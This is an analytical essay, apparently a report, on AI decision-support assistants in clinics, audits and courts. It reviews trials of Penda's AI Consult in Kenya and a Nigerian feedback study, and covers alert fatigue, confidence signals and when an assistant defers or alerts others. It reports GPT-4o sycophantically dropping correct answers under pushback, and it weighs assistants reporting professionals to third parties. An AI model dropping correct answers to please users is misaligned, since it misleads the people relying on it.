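Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half its clinicians access to AI Consult. For the rest, the software generated alerts without displaying them, which let the researchers see what it would have flagged. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool then looked for errors in a sample of the records. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

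From March on, clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. This meant one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits. In February, when the tool was new, the reductions were 6 and 4 percent, and either could have been due to chance.

The difference between the two periods shows that an objection may achieve little by itself. At the start, 35 to 40 percent of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Slow software was partly to blame. Penda fixed it, appointed experienced users to coach colleagues, and told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against others. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among the rest. The study cannot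 separate the effect of the alerts from that of the coaching and the rankings.

Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent. This suggests that they were learning to avoid the mistakes that triggered alerts, though they may also have been learning to write notes that the model wouldn't flag. However, the clinician's part of the visit took longer with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

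The colours were informative, but a green checkmark was far from a guarantee that a record had no errors. The table gives the share of records in which reviewers found an error, by the last colour the model assigned. It includes records from clinicians without the tool, who never saw the colours.

| Last colour | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
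| Green | 21% | 34% |

Reviewers often disagreed about what counted as an error, so some of these errors are debatable. Even so, a clinician who takes green to mean "correct" will miss many errors. An assistant that speaks up only about serious errors needs to make clear that its silence doesn't mean approval.

### Better records, with no clear benefit to patients

A randomised trial in the same network followed almost immediately (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025, and randomly assigned which of the 103 clinical officers had AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit for unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to a higher level of care, a missed diagnosis and death.

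Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0 percent of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The adjusted and unadjusted results can point in opposite directions because clinics' patients were not evenly split between the two groups. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial is compatible with either a useful reduction in failures or a slight increase.

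The trial was too small to settle the matter. Its designers had planned for a tool that would halve treatment failure, from 2 to 1 percent. In NPR's report *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan were each about 70 percent higher with AI Consult. But the trial detected no improvement in several specific decisions, including the use of antibiotics for fever and the treatment of high blood pressure, so a tool that checks notes may improve the notes more than the care.

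The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts, along with what the clinicians did about them:

| | Share of the 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|
| Panel rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Panel rated the advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Clinician followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Clinician did not follow it | 23.2% |
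| Panel judged the clinician's response unjustified | 71.6% |

This looks like large-scale underreliance, and outright rejection was the smaller part of it. The panel found 716 responses unjustified, but clinicians rejected only 232 alerts. Even if all 232 rejections and all 195 cases of full compliance were unjustified, at least 289 of the 573 partial responses must have been too. Many clinicians read the objection, accepted some of it and left out something the panel thought necessary. Partial responses like these would be easier to spot if the objection asked for one specific change.

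The panel worked from written records, so it may have faulted some decisions that were made for good reasons. In the survey by Korom and colleagues, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Still, hidden reasons would have to be very common to explain 716 unjustified responses out of 1,000.

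### When the assistant comments on everything

Unlike AI Consult, the model tested in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) did not sort its objections by severity. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw a total of 660 patients. For each patient, the health worker drafted a plan, read the model's feedback and revised the plan. The health workers thus made their own judgment first, and the model criticized it rather than giving an independent second opinion. A physician then examined and treated every patient separately, so neither version of the plan affected the patient's care.

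The researchers told the model to be concise, but it still recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient. They had GPT-5 classify each recommendation, using the physician's own plan as the standard. About 53 percent would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35 percent would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect.

Health workers followed 34 percent of the recommendations. The study's averages show how well they chose:

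| Type of recommendation | Followed when it led towards the physician's plan | Followed when it led away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| All, including changes to the notes | 37% | 34% |

The last row looks like a case where the correct-switch and wrong-switch rates are almost equal. Health workers who choose no better than this gain only because the model makes more good suggestions than bad ones. Per patient, they adopted 0.74 changes towards the physician's plan and 0.44 away from it. The physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in the revised plans, although other doctors who later reviewed a selection of the notes rated them more highly.

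The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, and a recommendation that departs from it may occasionally be right. But the health workers were clearly not filtering the advice as a "human in the loop" is supposed to, and they did not notice the problem. They said the model had helped them provide better care in 95 percent of cases and reported an error in 0.5 percent.

A correct objection can lead the user to make the wrong change. In one case, a health worker planned to test a patient for malaria and prescribe an antimalarial. The model advised confirming that the test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker then removed the test from the plan but kept the drug. The test would have been positive. An instruction such as "keep the test, and give the drug only if it is positive" would have been harder to misread.

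The Kenyan panel approved 92 percent of the red alerts, while only 53 percent of the recommendations in Kano led towards the physician's plan. These figures measure different things, so they don't allow a fair comparison of the tools. Still, the gap is what we would expect if a model is more often right about the few problems it rates as serious than about everything it could mention.

### How many objections are too many?

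Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts as unimportant ones accumulate. Because of it, a professional may correct fewer errors when the assistant points out more of them.

Suppose that 10 of a physician's 100 plans contain a serious error. A selective assistant objects to 12 plans, including 8 of those 10, and the physician acts on three-quarters of the objections, which corrects 6 serious errors. A talkative assistant objects to 60 plans, including all 10 with serious errors, but the physician is tired of trivial comments and acts on only 40 percent of the objections, which corrects 4. The talkative assistant does better only if the physician acts on more than 60 percent of its objections. These numbers are invented, but Penda met the same problem in testing. Korom and colleagues write that when the threshold for an alert was too low, clinicians could begin to ignore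 the alerts.

A high threshold for alerts can also leave problems unnoticed. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate and recommended checking his heart. When she listened, she heard a sign of a congenital defect, which a specialist later confirmed. An assistant limited to red alerts would not have flagged it. Njeri also said she finds the tool's recommendations helpful only about half the time, though seldom wrong. Yellow alerts suit advice of this quality because they are easy to ignore, but a busier clinician might have ignored this one.

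People stop paying attention to even excellent advice if it takes effort to obtain. In 2026 a hospital emergency department tested SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models. Yesil (2026) reports in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* that reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, yet physicians' use fell from 68 to 30 percent in four weeks. Each additional hour on shift cut the odds that a physician would open the software by 28 percent. At that rate, a physician with a 50 percent chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 12 percent chance six hours later.

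The physicians had to open SHAKED themselves, so the decline is not alert fatigue in the strict sense, which comes from too many interruptions. The pilot points to the risk that tired physicians will stop consulting an assistant just when they are most likely to make mistakes. That risk, together with Penda's experience of the button, favours an assistant that checks every decision without being asked but rarely interrupts.

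A physician who types a question into a chat app has already asked for an opinion, so an extra objection is less of a burden there than a pop-up is. The assistant should still raise the potassium concern first and mention minor points, such as the length of the course, separately.

### Criticise the plan or offer another?

Criticism of the physician's plan is quick to read and easy to check, because the physician has just thought about that plan. But it also keeps the discussion centred on the plan. A physician who hears only that the dose is too high will probably lower the dose and keep the drug. A complete alternative plan can break this anchoring, but it takes longer to read and gives the assistant more opportunities to introduce errors.

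Neither the Kenyan nor the Nigerian researchers compared the two approaches, so the case for either rests mostly on reasoning. In the opening case, if the assistant only criticizes the prescription, the physician is left with an infected patient and no treatment. If it only names another antibiotic, the suggestion might look like a matter of taste. The physician needs to know why the first drug is dangerous and what to do instead. AI Consult gives both a reason and an action with each alert.

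The assistant must then decide whether to repeat itself. During testing, AI Consult sometimes rechecked the record when a clinician acknowledged a red alert, which could set off one new alert after another before the clinician had finished typing. Penda's engineers fixed this because the repeated pop-ups were clinically inappropriate and contributed to alert fatigue.

In conversation, a model may instead drop a correct answer when the user pushes back, as GPT-4o nearly always did in the Lopez study. A new fact, such as a low potassium result from last week, is a good reason to reconsider. But "I've prescribed this for years" gives the assistant no information about this patient, so it should briefly repeat, only once, that the danger comes from the combination with her heart drugs.

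### Making the disagreement checkable

An assistant that says "I disagree with this antibiotic" encourages the physician to decide whom to trust. The physician could settle the disagreement more reliably by checking the specific assumption they differ on. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, 2026) proposes a system for this called premise governance.

A premise, in this system, is a claim that helps to justify an action. It is "load-bearing" if the action depends on whether it is true. The software keeps a list of premises outside the language model and gives each one a status: draft, contested, committed or rejected. A premise becomes committed only when the evidence for it meets a standard that the expert has set. In the opening case, the list might look like this:

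| Premise of the plan | Status | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| She has a bacterial bladder infection | Draft, because the record has no urine culture | A culture |
| Her potassium will stay safe during a week on this antibiotic | Contested, because both her heart drugs can also raise it | The drug references, and blood tests before and during treatment |
| No safer antibiotic would work | Draft | The culture, her allergies and her kidney function |

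Jain distinguishes three kinds of disagreement, each with its own remedy. If the expert and the assistant differ over goals, they should restate the goal. If they differ over cause and effect, such as whether an antibiotic will raise a patient's potassium, they should investigate. If they differ over how much evidence is enough, such as whether to wait for a culture result, they have to negotiate a standard.

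The expert does not see the whole list. The assistant shows only the premise in dispute, the evidence against it, what would change if it were false, and one or two ways forward:

> Your plan depends on her potassium staying safe for a week on three drugs that can all raise it. I can't find a recent potassium or kidney result. A different antibiotic would avoid the problem. If you want to keep this one, what makes you expect her potassium to stay safe?

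The assistant should question a doubtful premise only when the answer could change the decision and is worth the expert's time, as Jain proposes. By this test, it can ask about the missing culture later if the physician would treat the infection today regardless, but it should raise the potassium now.

The proposal also includes a gate that blocks an action while any load-bearing premise remains uncommitted, unless the expert explicitly overrides it and the software logs the risk. The expert still makes the final decision, but the gate is firmer than a red alert, which requires an acknowledgement but not a decision about a named risk.

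The proposal's main weakness is that somebody has to choose the right premises. "Her potassium is normal" sounds close to the premise in the table, but a normal blood test today would confirm it even though the antibiotic could still raise her potassium by Friday. A wrongly worded premise labeled "committed" would then falsely reassure the physician. The method also cannot expose an assumption that the physician and the assistant share but neither has written down. Njeri's colleagues may see five or six patients an hour, which leaves little time to maintain lists.

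Jain illustrates the idea with a physics teacher whose student does well on drills but cannot explain Newton's third law. Jain offers predictions for others to test but no experiment. The full system may be too cumbersome for a clinic, but its central recommendation is easier to adopt, since any assistant can name the assumption it disputes and say what would settle the question.

### When the professional goes ahead anyway

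Suppose the physician has read and understood the objection and still decides to prescribe the antibiotic. The assistant could say nothing more, make sure its objection is kept on record, or alert someone else.

One argument for deferring to the physician is that they may know things the assistant doesn't, such as that they have arranged a blood test but not yet recorded it. The assistant may also be wrong, as the Kenyan panel thought it was in about one red alert in 25. The physician holds the licence and is responsible for the result. If the assistant keeps pressing its objection, the physician may stop consulting it, and future patients will lose whatever protection it offered.

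But deference assumes that the physician has weighed the objection, and the Kenyan trial suggests that clinicians often respond inadequately to good objections. Korom and colleagues describe an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen levels who later died. AI Consult had generated several red alerts that recommended checking the child's breathing again and giving oxygen. At that stage, red alerts did not display reliably and the software did not track whether clinicians had acknowledged them, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw these.

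A record would have answered that question. Records also help in less tragic cases, because the operator can look for patterns in the objections its staff reject. If many clinicians reject the same alert for the same good reason, as with injections for patients who are vomiting, the operator should correct the alert. If one clinician rejects far more than colleagues do, that clinician may need help. Penda used its figures in this way, and unresolved red alerts became much less common. However, the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved improved for a time and then slipped back.

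Recording objections also has drawbacks. A physician who expects a lawyer to read the log one day has a motive to follow the assistant even when it is wrong, which would raise the wrong-switch rate. If managers rank clinicians by unresolved alerts, clinicians could also learn to turn a light green by rewording the note without changing the treatment. A fair record would therefore include the physician's reason alongside the objection, and the operator would judge the reason rather than just count refusals.

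Alerting someone else is the most intrusive response, and the Kenyan and Nigerian studies did not test it. Penda's managers reviewed unresolved alerts and coached clinicians, but the software did not alert a senior colleague while the patient was still in the room. One of the open questions Jain lists is how a system should learn when to escalate. The argument for escalating is that the patient bears the risk, and a second person could prevent a death, while a log would only help to explain it afterwards.

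Penda's clinics record more than 1,000 visits a day, so it would be difficult for the software to refer every unresolved red alert to a senior clinician. If 20 percent of visits ended with one, that clinician would receive about 200 referrals a day and would soon suffer from alert fatigue too. Professionals might also tell an assistant less if they knew that it could report them, which would leave it with less information for catching their errors. In an ordinary chat app, the assistant usually has nobody to alert and no way to confirm that the patient is real.

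These arguments support a graduated response. The assistant should normally defer once the physician has answered the specific objection, and the operator should keep a record when the possible harm is serious. The assistant should alert a third person only if the harm would be grave, the evidence is easy to check and there is still time to prevent the harm. Even then, it should do so only under a procedure that the operator has set up and explained to its staff in advance. The opening case could qualify in a hospital where a pharmacist reviews each prescription before the patient receives the drug. The assistant could attach its objection and the physician's reason to the prescription, and the pharmacist could check the interaction and phone the physician before the patient takes the first tablet.

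## Should the assistant show more uncertainty?

Whether an assistant doubts the right claims matters more than how much doubt it expresses. Assistants make mistakes, but a physician can't tell from a general warning which claim to check.

### Scoring stated confidence

Researchers often grade stated confidence with the Brier score. For each recommendation, they take the assistant's stated probability of being right and subtract the outcome, which is 1 if the recommendation was right and 0 if it was wrong. They then square the differences and average them:

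**Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²**

A lower score is better. Suppose an assistant makes ten recommendations and seven are right.

| What the assistant says | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 98 percent every time | (7 × 0.02² + 3 × 0.98²) ÷ 10 | 0.288 |
| 70 percent every time | (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 | 0.21 |
| 50 percent every time | 0.5² | 0.25 |
| 95 percent on six that are all right, 25 percent on four of which one is right | (6 × 0.05² + 0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) ÷ 10 | 0.077 |

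An assistant that is right 70 percent of the time but always states 98 percent confidence is overconfident, and showing more uncertainty would improve its score. The best single figure it can give is 70 percent, and going down to 50 would make the score worse again. Always saying 70 percent makes the assistant perfectly calibrated, but the physician still can't tell which three of every ten recommendations are wrong.

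The assistant that varies its confidence is hardly more uncertain overall, since its confidence averages 67 percent. It scores far better because it gives low confidence mostly to the wrong recommendations. A physician with time to check four of the ten would check the four doubtful ones and find all three errors. Checking four at random would find 1.2 errors on average.

The Brier score weighs every error equally, so a wrong clinic address counts as much as a fatal drug combination. An operator who cares about the difference has to score dangerous recommendations separately.

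### A trial with a traffic light

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi and colleagues, posted June 2026) tested whether a confidence signal improves physicians' decisions. In the study, 72 physicians trained in using AI worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

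The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to set the physicians' expectations. The second was a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, both derived from the average of three language models from different families.

Reviewers graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). For comparison, planted errors had lowered scores by 14.0 points in the team's 2025 trial.

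The traffic light is the likelier cause of the gain because it can show a physician which recommendations are wrong. A benchmark figure, such as 70 percent, is the same for every case. But the researchers tested the cues together, and the benchmark figure may have changed how carefully physicians read everything. The single average also doesn't show whether physicians resisted more bad advice, accepted more good advice or did both.

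The signal also came from other models, not from the assistant's own words. The trial therefore supports using other models to check the assistant's answers, but it provides little evidence about an assistant that says "I'm not sure".

A warning light is also more useful when half of the recommendations are wrong than in ordinary practice, where fewer are. Suppose a light turns red for 80 percent of wrong recommendations and 10 percent of right ones. If 50 of 100 recommendations are wrong, it gives 40 correct warnings and 5 false alarms, so 89 percent of its warnings are correct. If only 15 are wrong, it gives 12 correct warnings and 8.5 false alarms, so the share falls to 59 percent and physicians would have more reason to start ignoring it.

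### Where a confidence signal can come from

| Source | How it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own statement | The assistant says in words or numbers how sure it is. | Models are often overconfident. |
| Repeated sampling | Software asks the model the same question many times and measures how often the answers match. | It misses errors that the model makes every time. |
| Agreement between models | Other models answer the question or rate the answer. | It misses errors that the models share. |
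| Checkable citations | The assistant links its answer to passages that the professional can read. | A passage on the right subject can seem to support a wrong answer. |

A model's own statement of its confidence is the easiest signal of uncertainty to get, and the only one that works in any chat app. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. Lower scores are better, and guessing among the four options while always stating 25 percent would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Developers have since released stronger models, and the test's puzzles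 are very different from professional decisions such as prescribing. But the range of scores shows that an operator cannot assume a model's stated confidence is informative until somebody has tested it.

A model's average confidence can match its accuracy and still mislead users. According to Luis Sánchez, who works for the AI company Toryx, a model may state the same confidence whether it is right or wrong. In a chart-reading quiz from Sánchez's paper, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated 97.9 percent confidence on average and was right 97.1 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 was equally accurate but stated only 89.3 percent confidence, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8 percent and was right 84.3 percent of the time. On a harder task, where six models had to find answers in a folder of financial documents padded with irrelevant ones, accuracy fell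 to between 67.5 and 80.5 percent. These exact accuracies are less certain than they look, because an audit found that several of the paper's conclusions depend on how the automatic grader marked answers.

Another test is whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79 percent, and a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly, or more than half of those it did not get right. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on an earlier version of the test, the rate for OpenAI's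 models fell from 92 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent with GPT-6 Astra. Because the most accurate model does not have the lowest hallucination rate, a hospital choosing between models should look at both accuracy and hallucination rate.

Stated confidence can still help rank answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and estimate its chance of success on each. They excluded 13 after an audit and had it attempt the other 87. The estimates had an AUROC of 0.714, which means that the model would have given a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The assistant in the worked example that varies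 its confidence would score 93 percent on the same measure, counting ties as half.

Repeated sampling does not depend on the model's self-reports, and in the study by Guo and colleagues it identified the questions on which GPT-5.4 was most easily swayed. However, it requires many model calls for each question, and it would not have flagged the harmful suggestions that GPT-4o repeated consistently in the Lopez study.

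A second model can catch mistakes that the first makes consistently. If three models were each wrong in 15 percent of cases, independently of each other, all three would be wrong together in only about 1 case in 300. In practice, models learn from much of the same text, so they will share more errors than that. Tundra Space's *Scalable Clinical Oversight of Large Language Models Via Uncertainty Triangulation* describes a Chinese trial of software that will refer unreliable diagnoses of coronary heart disease subtypes to clinicians. It will identify them using disagreement between models, inconsistency across repeated answers and a critique of the reasoning. The trial, which has not yet begun recruiting, will test whether physicians can review AI diagnoses faster without losing accuracy.

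### When a citation seems to support the answer

A citation differs from the other signals because the professional can check it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how 46 physicians working in dermatology used citations. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an AI system's answers with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could change their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

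The physicians' judgments of the citations contained real information. On questions that three physicians had rated, the system was right 92.9 percent of the time when most of them found a supporting citation, and 65.8 percent when they did not. The citations also strongly predicted whether a physician would switch:

| | Physician found a supporting citation | Physician found none |
|---|---|---|
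| Correct-switch rate | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| Wrong-switch rate | 65% (15 of 23) | 8% (2 of 25) |

Physicians gave up a correct answer about two-thirds of the time when a wrong answer seemed to have support. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the claim. In the opening case, a guideline that recommends trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for bladder infections is a real source, but it does not show that the drug is safe with spironolactone.

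Physicians also reacted too strongly when they found no support. In those disagreements the system was right 50 times and the physician 25 times, so always switching to the system's answer would have gained a net 25 right answers. The physicians gained a net 15, because they rejected 33 good corrections along with 23 bad ones. Their caution would have been justified if a wrong switch did more than about 1.4 times (33 ÷ 23) as much harm as a missed correction.

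The wrong-switch rates rest on only 48 decisions. The researchers did not vary the citations, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously. To test this, an experiment would have to pair both right and wrong answers with both good and bad citations. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing software that flags when its search found little and distinguishes a source that proves the answer from one that is only on the same subject.

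### What readers understand by "possible"

An assistant with a well-calibrated estimate still has to communicate it to the physician. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) summarises studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 percent, with an average of 42. People also took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event's consequences were more severe, even when the underlying frequency was the same. A physician may therefore read "possible cardiac arrest" as more likely than "possible nausea", even if the assistant's estimate is the same for both.

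Fixed scales can make the wording more consistent. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches hedges to a model's confidence using a meta-analysis that placed 35 expressions between "impossible" and "definite". But the physician may use the words differently, so it is safer to add a number, provided somebody has checked the numbers.

Small changes in phrasing can also matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but...". The first phrase makes clear that the speaker doubts their own answer, while the second could equally describe a gap in medical knowledge.

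The assistant's words may also fail to reflect the model's confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites work showing that models' hedges are often miscalibrated and do not reliably match their internal confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research in which models favoured decisive answers over hedged ones, and were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If professional assistants behave the same way, they will be less likely to explain probabilities when a binding decision could do more harm.

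### Warnings, scores and explanations

Evidence suggests that people do respond to general warnings about AI, but the warnings may just replace overreliance with underreliance. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes an experiment with 500 participants in which information about AI's risks reduced trust in language models, particularly when the risks concerned health, but did not make participants more confident in deciding when to rely on the models. Those who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust, also without gaining confidence.

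More specific signals carry the opposite danger, because a high figure gives the physician a reason not to check. If one of the six recommendations marked 95 percent were wrong, the Brier score in the example would rise from 0.077 to 0.167, and a physician who checked only the four doubtful ones would miss the error. Penda's green checkmarks carried the same risk, since many records with one contained errors. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. The increase was at most 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and it is a problem only if the AI's certainty is unjustified.

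Villavicencio and colleagues compared ways of displaying uncertainty. Their analysis covered 192 people with no medical occupation, who answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini. Half of the model's answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty display, while the others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on words the model had assigned a low probability.

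| Display | Participants' answers that were right | Participants' answers that matched the AI's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 67.4% |
| Score for the whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| Score for each step | 64.6% | 66.9% |
| Shading on words | 64.8% | 73.0% |

No display of uncertainty significantly changed accuracy. Shading words was meant to point out weak spots, but it increased agreement with the AI. Participants who saw scores for each step clicked a link in the AI's answer for 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent for those who saw no uncertainty, and did fewer web searches. The detailed display may have made them feel that the answer had already been checked. The scores came from a small, older model that was often overconfident, so better-placed uncertainty might have helped more. Physicians might also have used the displays better than laypeople.

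Explanations have a similarly poor record. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw the AI's answer and then an explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, while their accuracy went from 49.8 to 48.8 percent. They had been far too sceptical to begin with, even though they knew the AI was right about 76 percent of the time. Telling people an AI's overall accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that they will follow it when they should. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, explaining the AI's verdict or its uncertainty changed neither participants' confidence nor their own ratings of how much they relied on the AI. These results fit Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that explanations and displays of confidence had no effect on average.

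Showing uncertainty has helped in some studies. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a medical study by Tschandl and colleagues in which AI improved diagnostic accuracy more when it displayed its confidence. It also cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people made better decisions about when to rely on an AI if its explanations showed where and why it might fail than if they described its reasoning in general terms.

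### Naming the finding that would change the answer

That result suggests a more practical way to express doubt. The assistant can name the observation that would make its recommendation wrong. In the opening case, it might write:

> I advise against this antibiotic because it and both of her heart drugs can raise potassium. I would consider nitrofurantoin instead. Poor kidney function would rule that out, and so would fever or back pain, which could mean the infection has reached her kidneys. Do you have a recent kidney result, and have you checked for either symptom?

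If the assistant said only "I am 70 percent sure about nitrofurantoin," the physician would have to guess what the remaining doubt was about. The longer reply states the doubt as questions the physician can settle with a blood test and a short examination. It can also be useful when the model's percentages are unreliable, because the physician can check the kidney result without trusting the model's confidence.

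It matters how easily a professional can check the assistant's answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites research in which automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, increased when the AI's output was harder to confirm independently. Luis Sánchez proposes that each claim in financial work come with a "receipt" that traces it to specific evidence, so that the person who signs can check it first. If the assistant also states which finding would change its answer, the physician can look for evidence that may be missing from the record.

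However, no trial has tested this behaviour with professionals making binding decisions. The model could name the wrong finding, and a physician who rules it out may feel safer than before. It could also list so many conditions that nobody reads them. A sensible limit is one or two findings that the physician can check before acting and that would change the treatment. The potassium warning should not depend on any of them, since a normal potassium result today would not rule out a later rise.

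Software can still use the other signals in the background. It could sample the model repeatedly or consult a second model to detect a doubtful recommendation, then have the assistant identify the point of disagreement. If half of the answers recommend nitrofurantoin and half advise against it because the patient's kidney function is unknown, the physician needs to see the question about kidney function more than a yellow warning light.

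## Do judges and auditors need different behaviour from clinicians?

In the opening case, a blood test a few days into treatment would show whether the antibiotic had raised the patient's potassium. Judges and auditors rarely get such clear feedback. A judge who sets damages for pain may never learn whether the figure was right, and an equally competent colleague could have defended a different one. An auditor who accepts a bank's estimate of unpaid loans will eventually see how many borrowers default, but many defaults don't prove the estimate was unreasonable, because the economy may have worsened after the auditor signed.

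Without an agreed right answer, nobody can calculate a correct-switch or wrong-switch rate. *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in judicial decisions (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), focuses on predictions of reoffending and missed court dates because those have comparatively clear outcomes. It describes the legal correctness of an opinion as "intrinsically difficult to measure".

For judges and auditors, the reasoning also matters in itself. A patient recovers on the right drug even if the physician chose it for a bad reason, but a judgment gets part of its authority from the judge having heard the parties and thought the matter through. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that people may see human decisions as more legitimate than algorithmic ones, and that due process often gives them a right to review by an impartial decision-maker. To investors, an audit opinion means that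 somebody independent has examined the accounts. If an assistant did the thinking, the judge or auditor who signs is claiming to have done work they did not do, even if the answer is good.

### A stricter reader of the law than most judges

Suppose a driver from Kansas crashes in Nebraska and badly injures a passenger, also from Kansas. The passenger sues in South Dakota, and the court values her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska does not, so the judge has to decide which state's law applies. South Dakota uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Wyoming always uses the law of the place where the accident happened.

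Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann gave versions of this case to 61 US federal judges. They varied the court, the place of the accident and which party seemed more sympathetic, and they read South Dakota's test as pointing to the state where both parties live. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same materials to GPT-5. It gave the answer the designers counted as correct in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time.

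The judges' departures had a pattern, which is a reason to doubt that judges should simply follow the model. The judges applied the Kansas cap in 31 percent of cases, whereas the designers' reading of the law called for it in 46 percent. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges were reluctant to deny a badly injured person full compensation. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under Wyoming's fixed rule and 17 under South Dakota's flexible standard, as one would expect if judges were using the discretion that a standard gives them.

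If the judges had always followed GPT-5, about 15 more plaintiffs in every 100 would have had their damages cut by $500,000. A formalist, who thinks judges should apply the rules whatever the result, would count those cuts as corrected errors. A legal realist, who thinks judges do and sometimes should depart from the rules for the sake of justice or good policy, might count some of them as new errors. More data about the model's accuracy would not settle that disagreement.

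An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, had GPT-4o decide a war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had already decided for a study by Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The versions of the case varied in whether the precedent favoured upholding or reversing the conviction, and in whether the defendant was remorseful or openly contemptuous of the tribunal, which had no bearing on the legal question. When the precedent favoured upholding, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs with the remorseful defendant and 24 of 25 with the contemptuous one. The judges upheld it 40 percent of the time for the remorseful defendant and every time for the contemptuous one.

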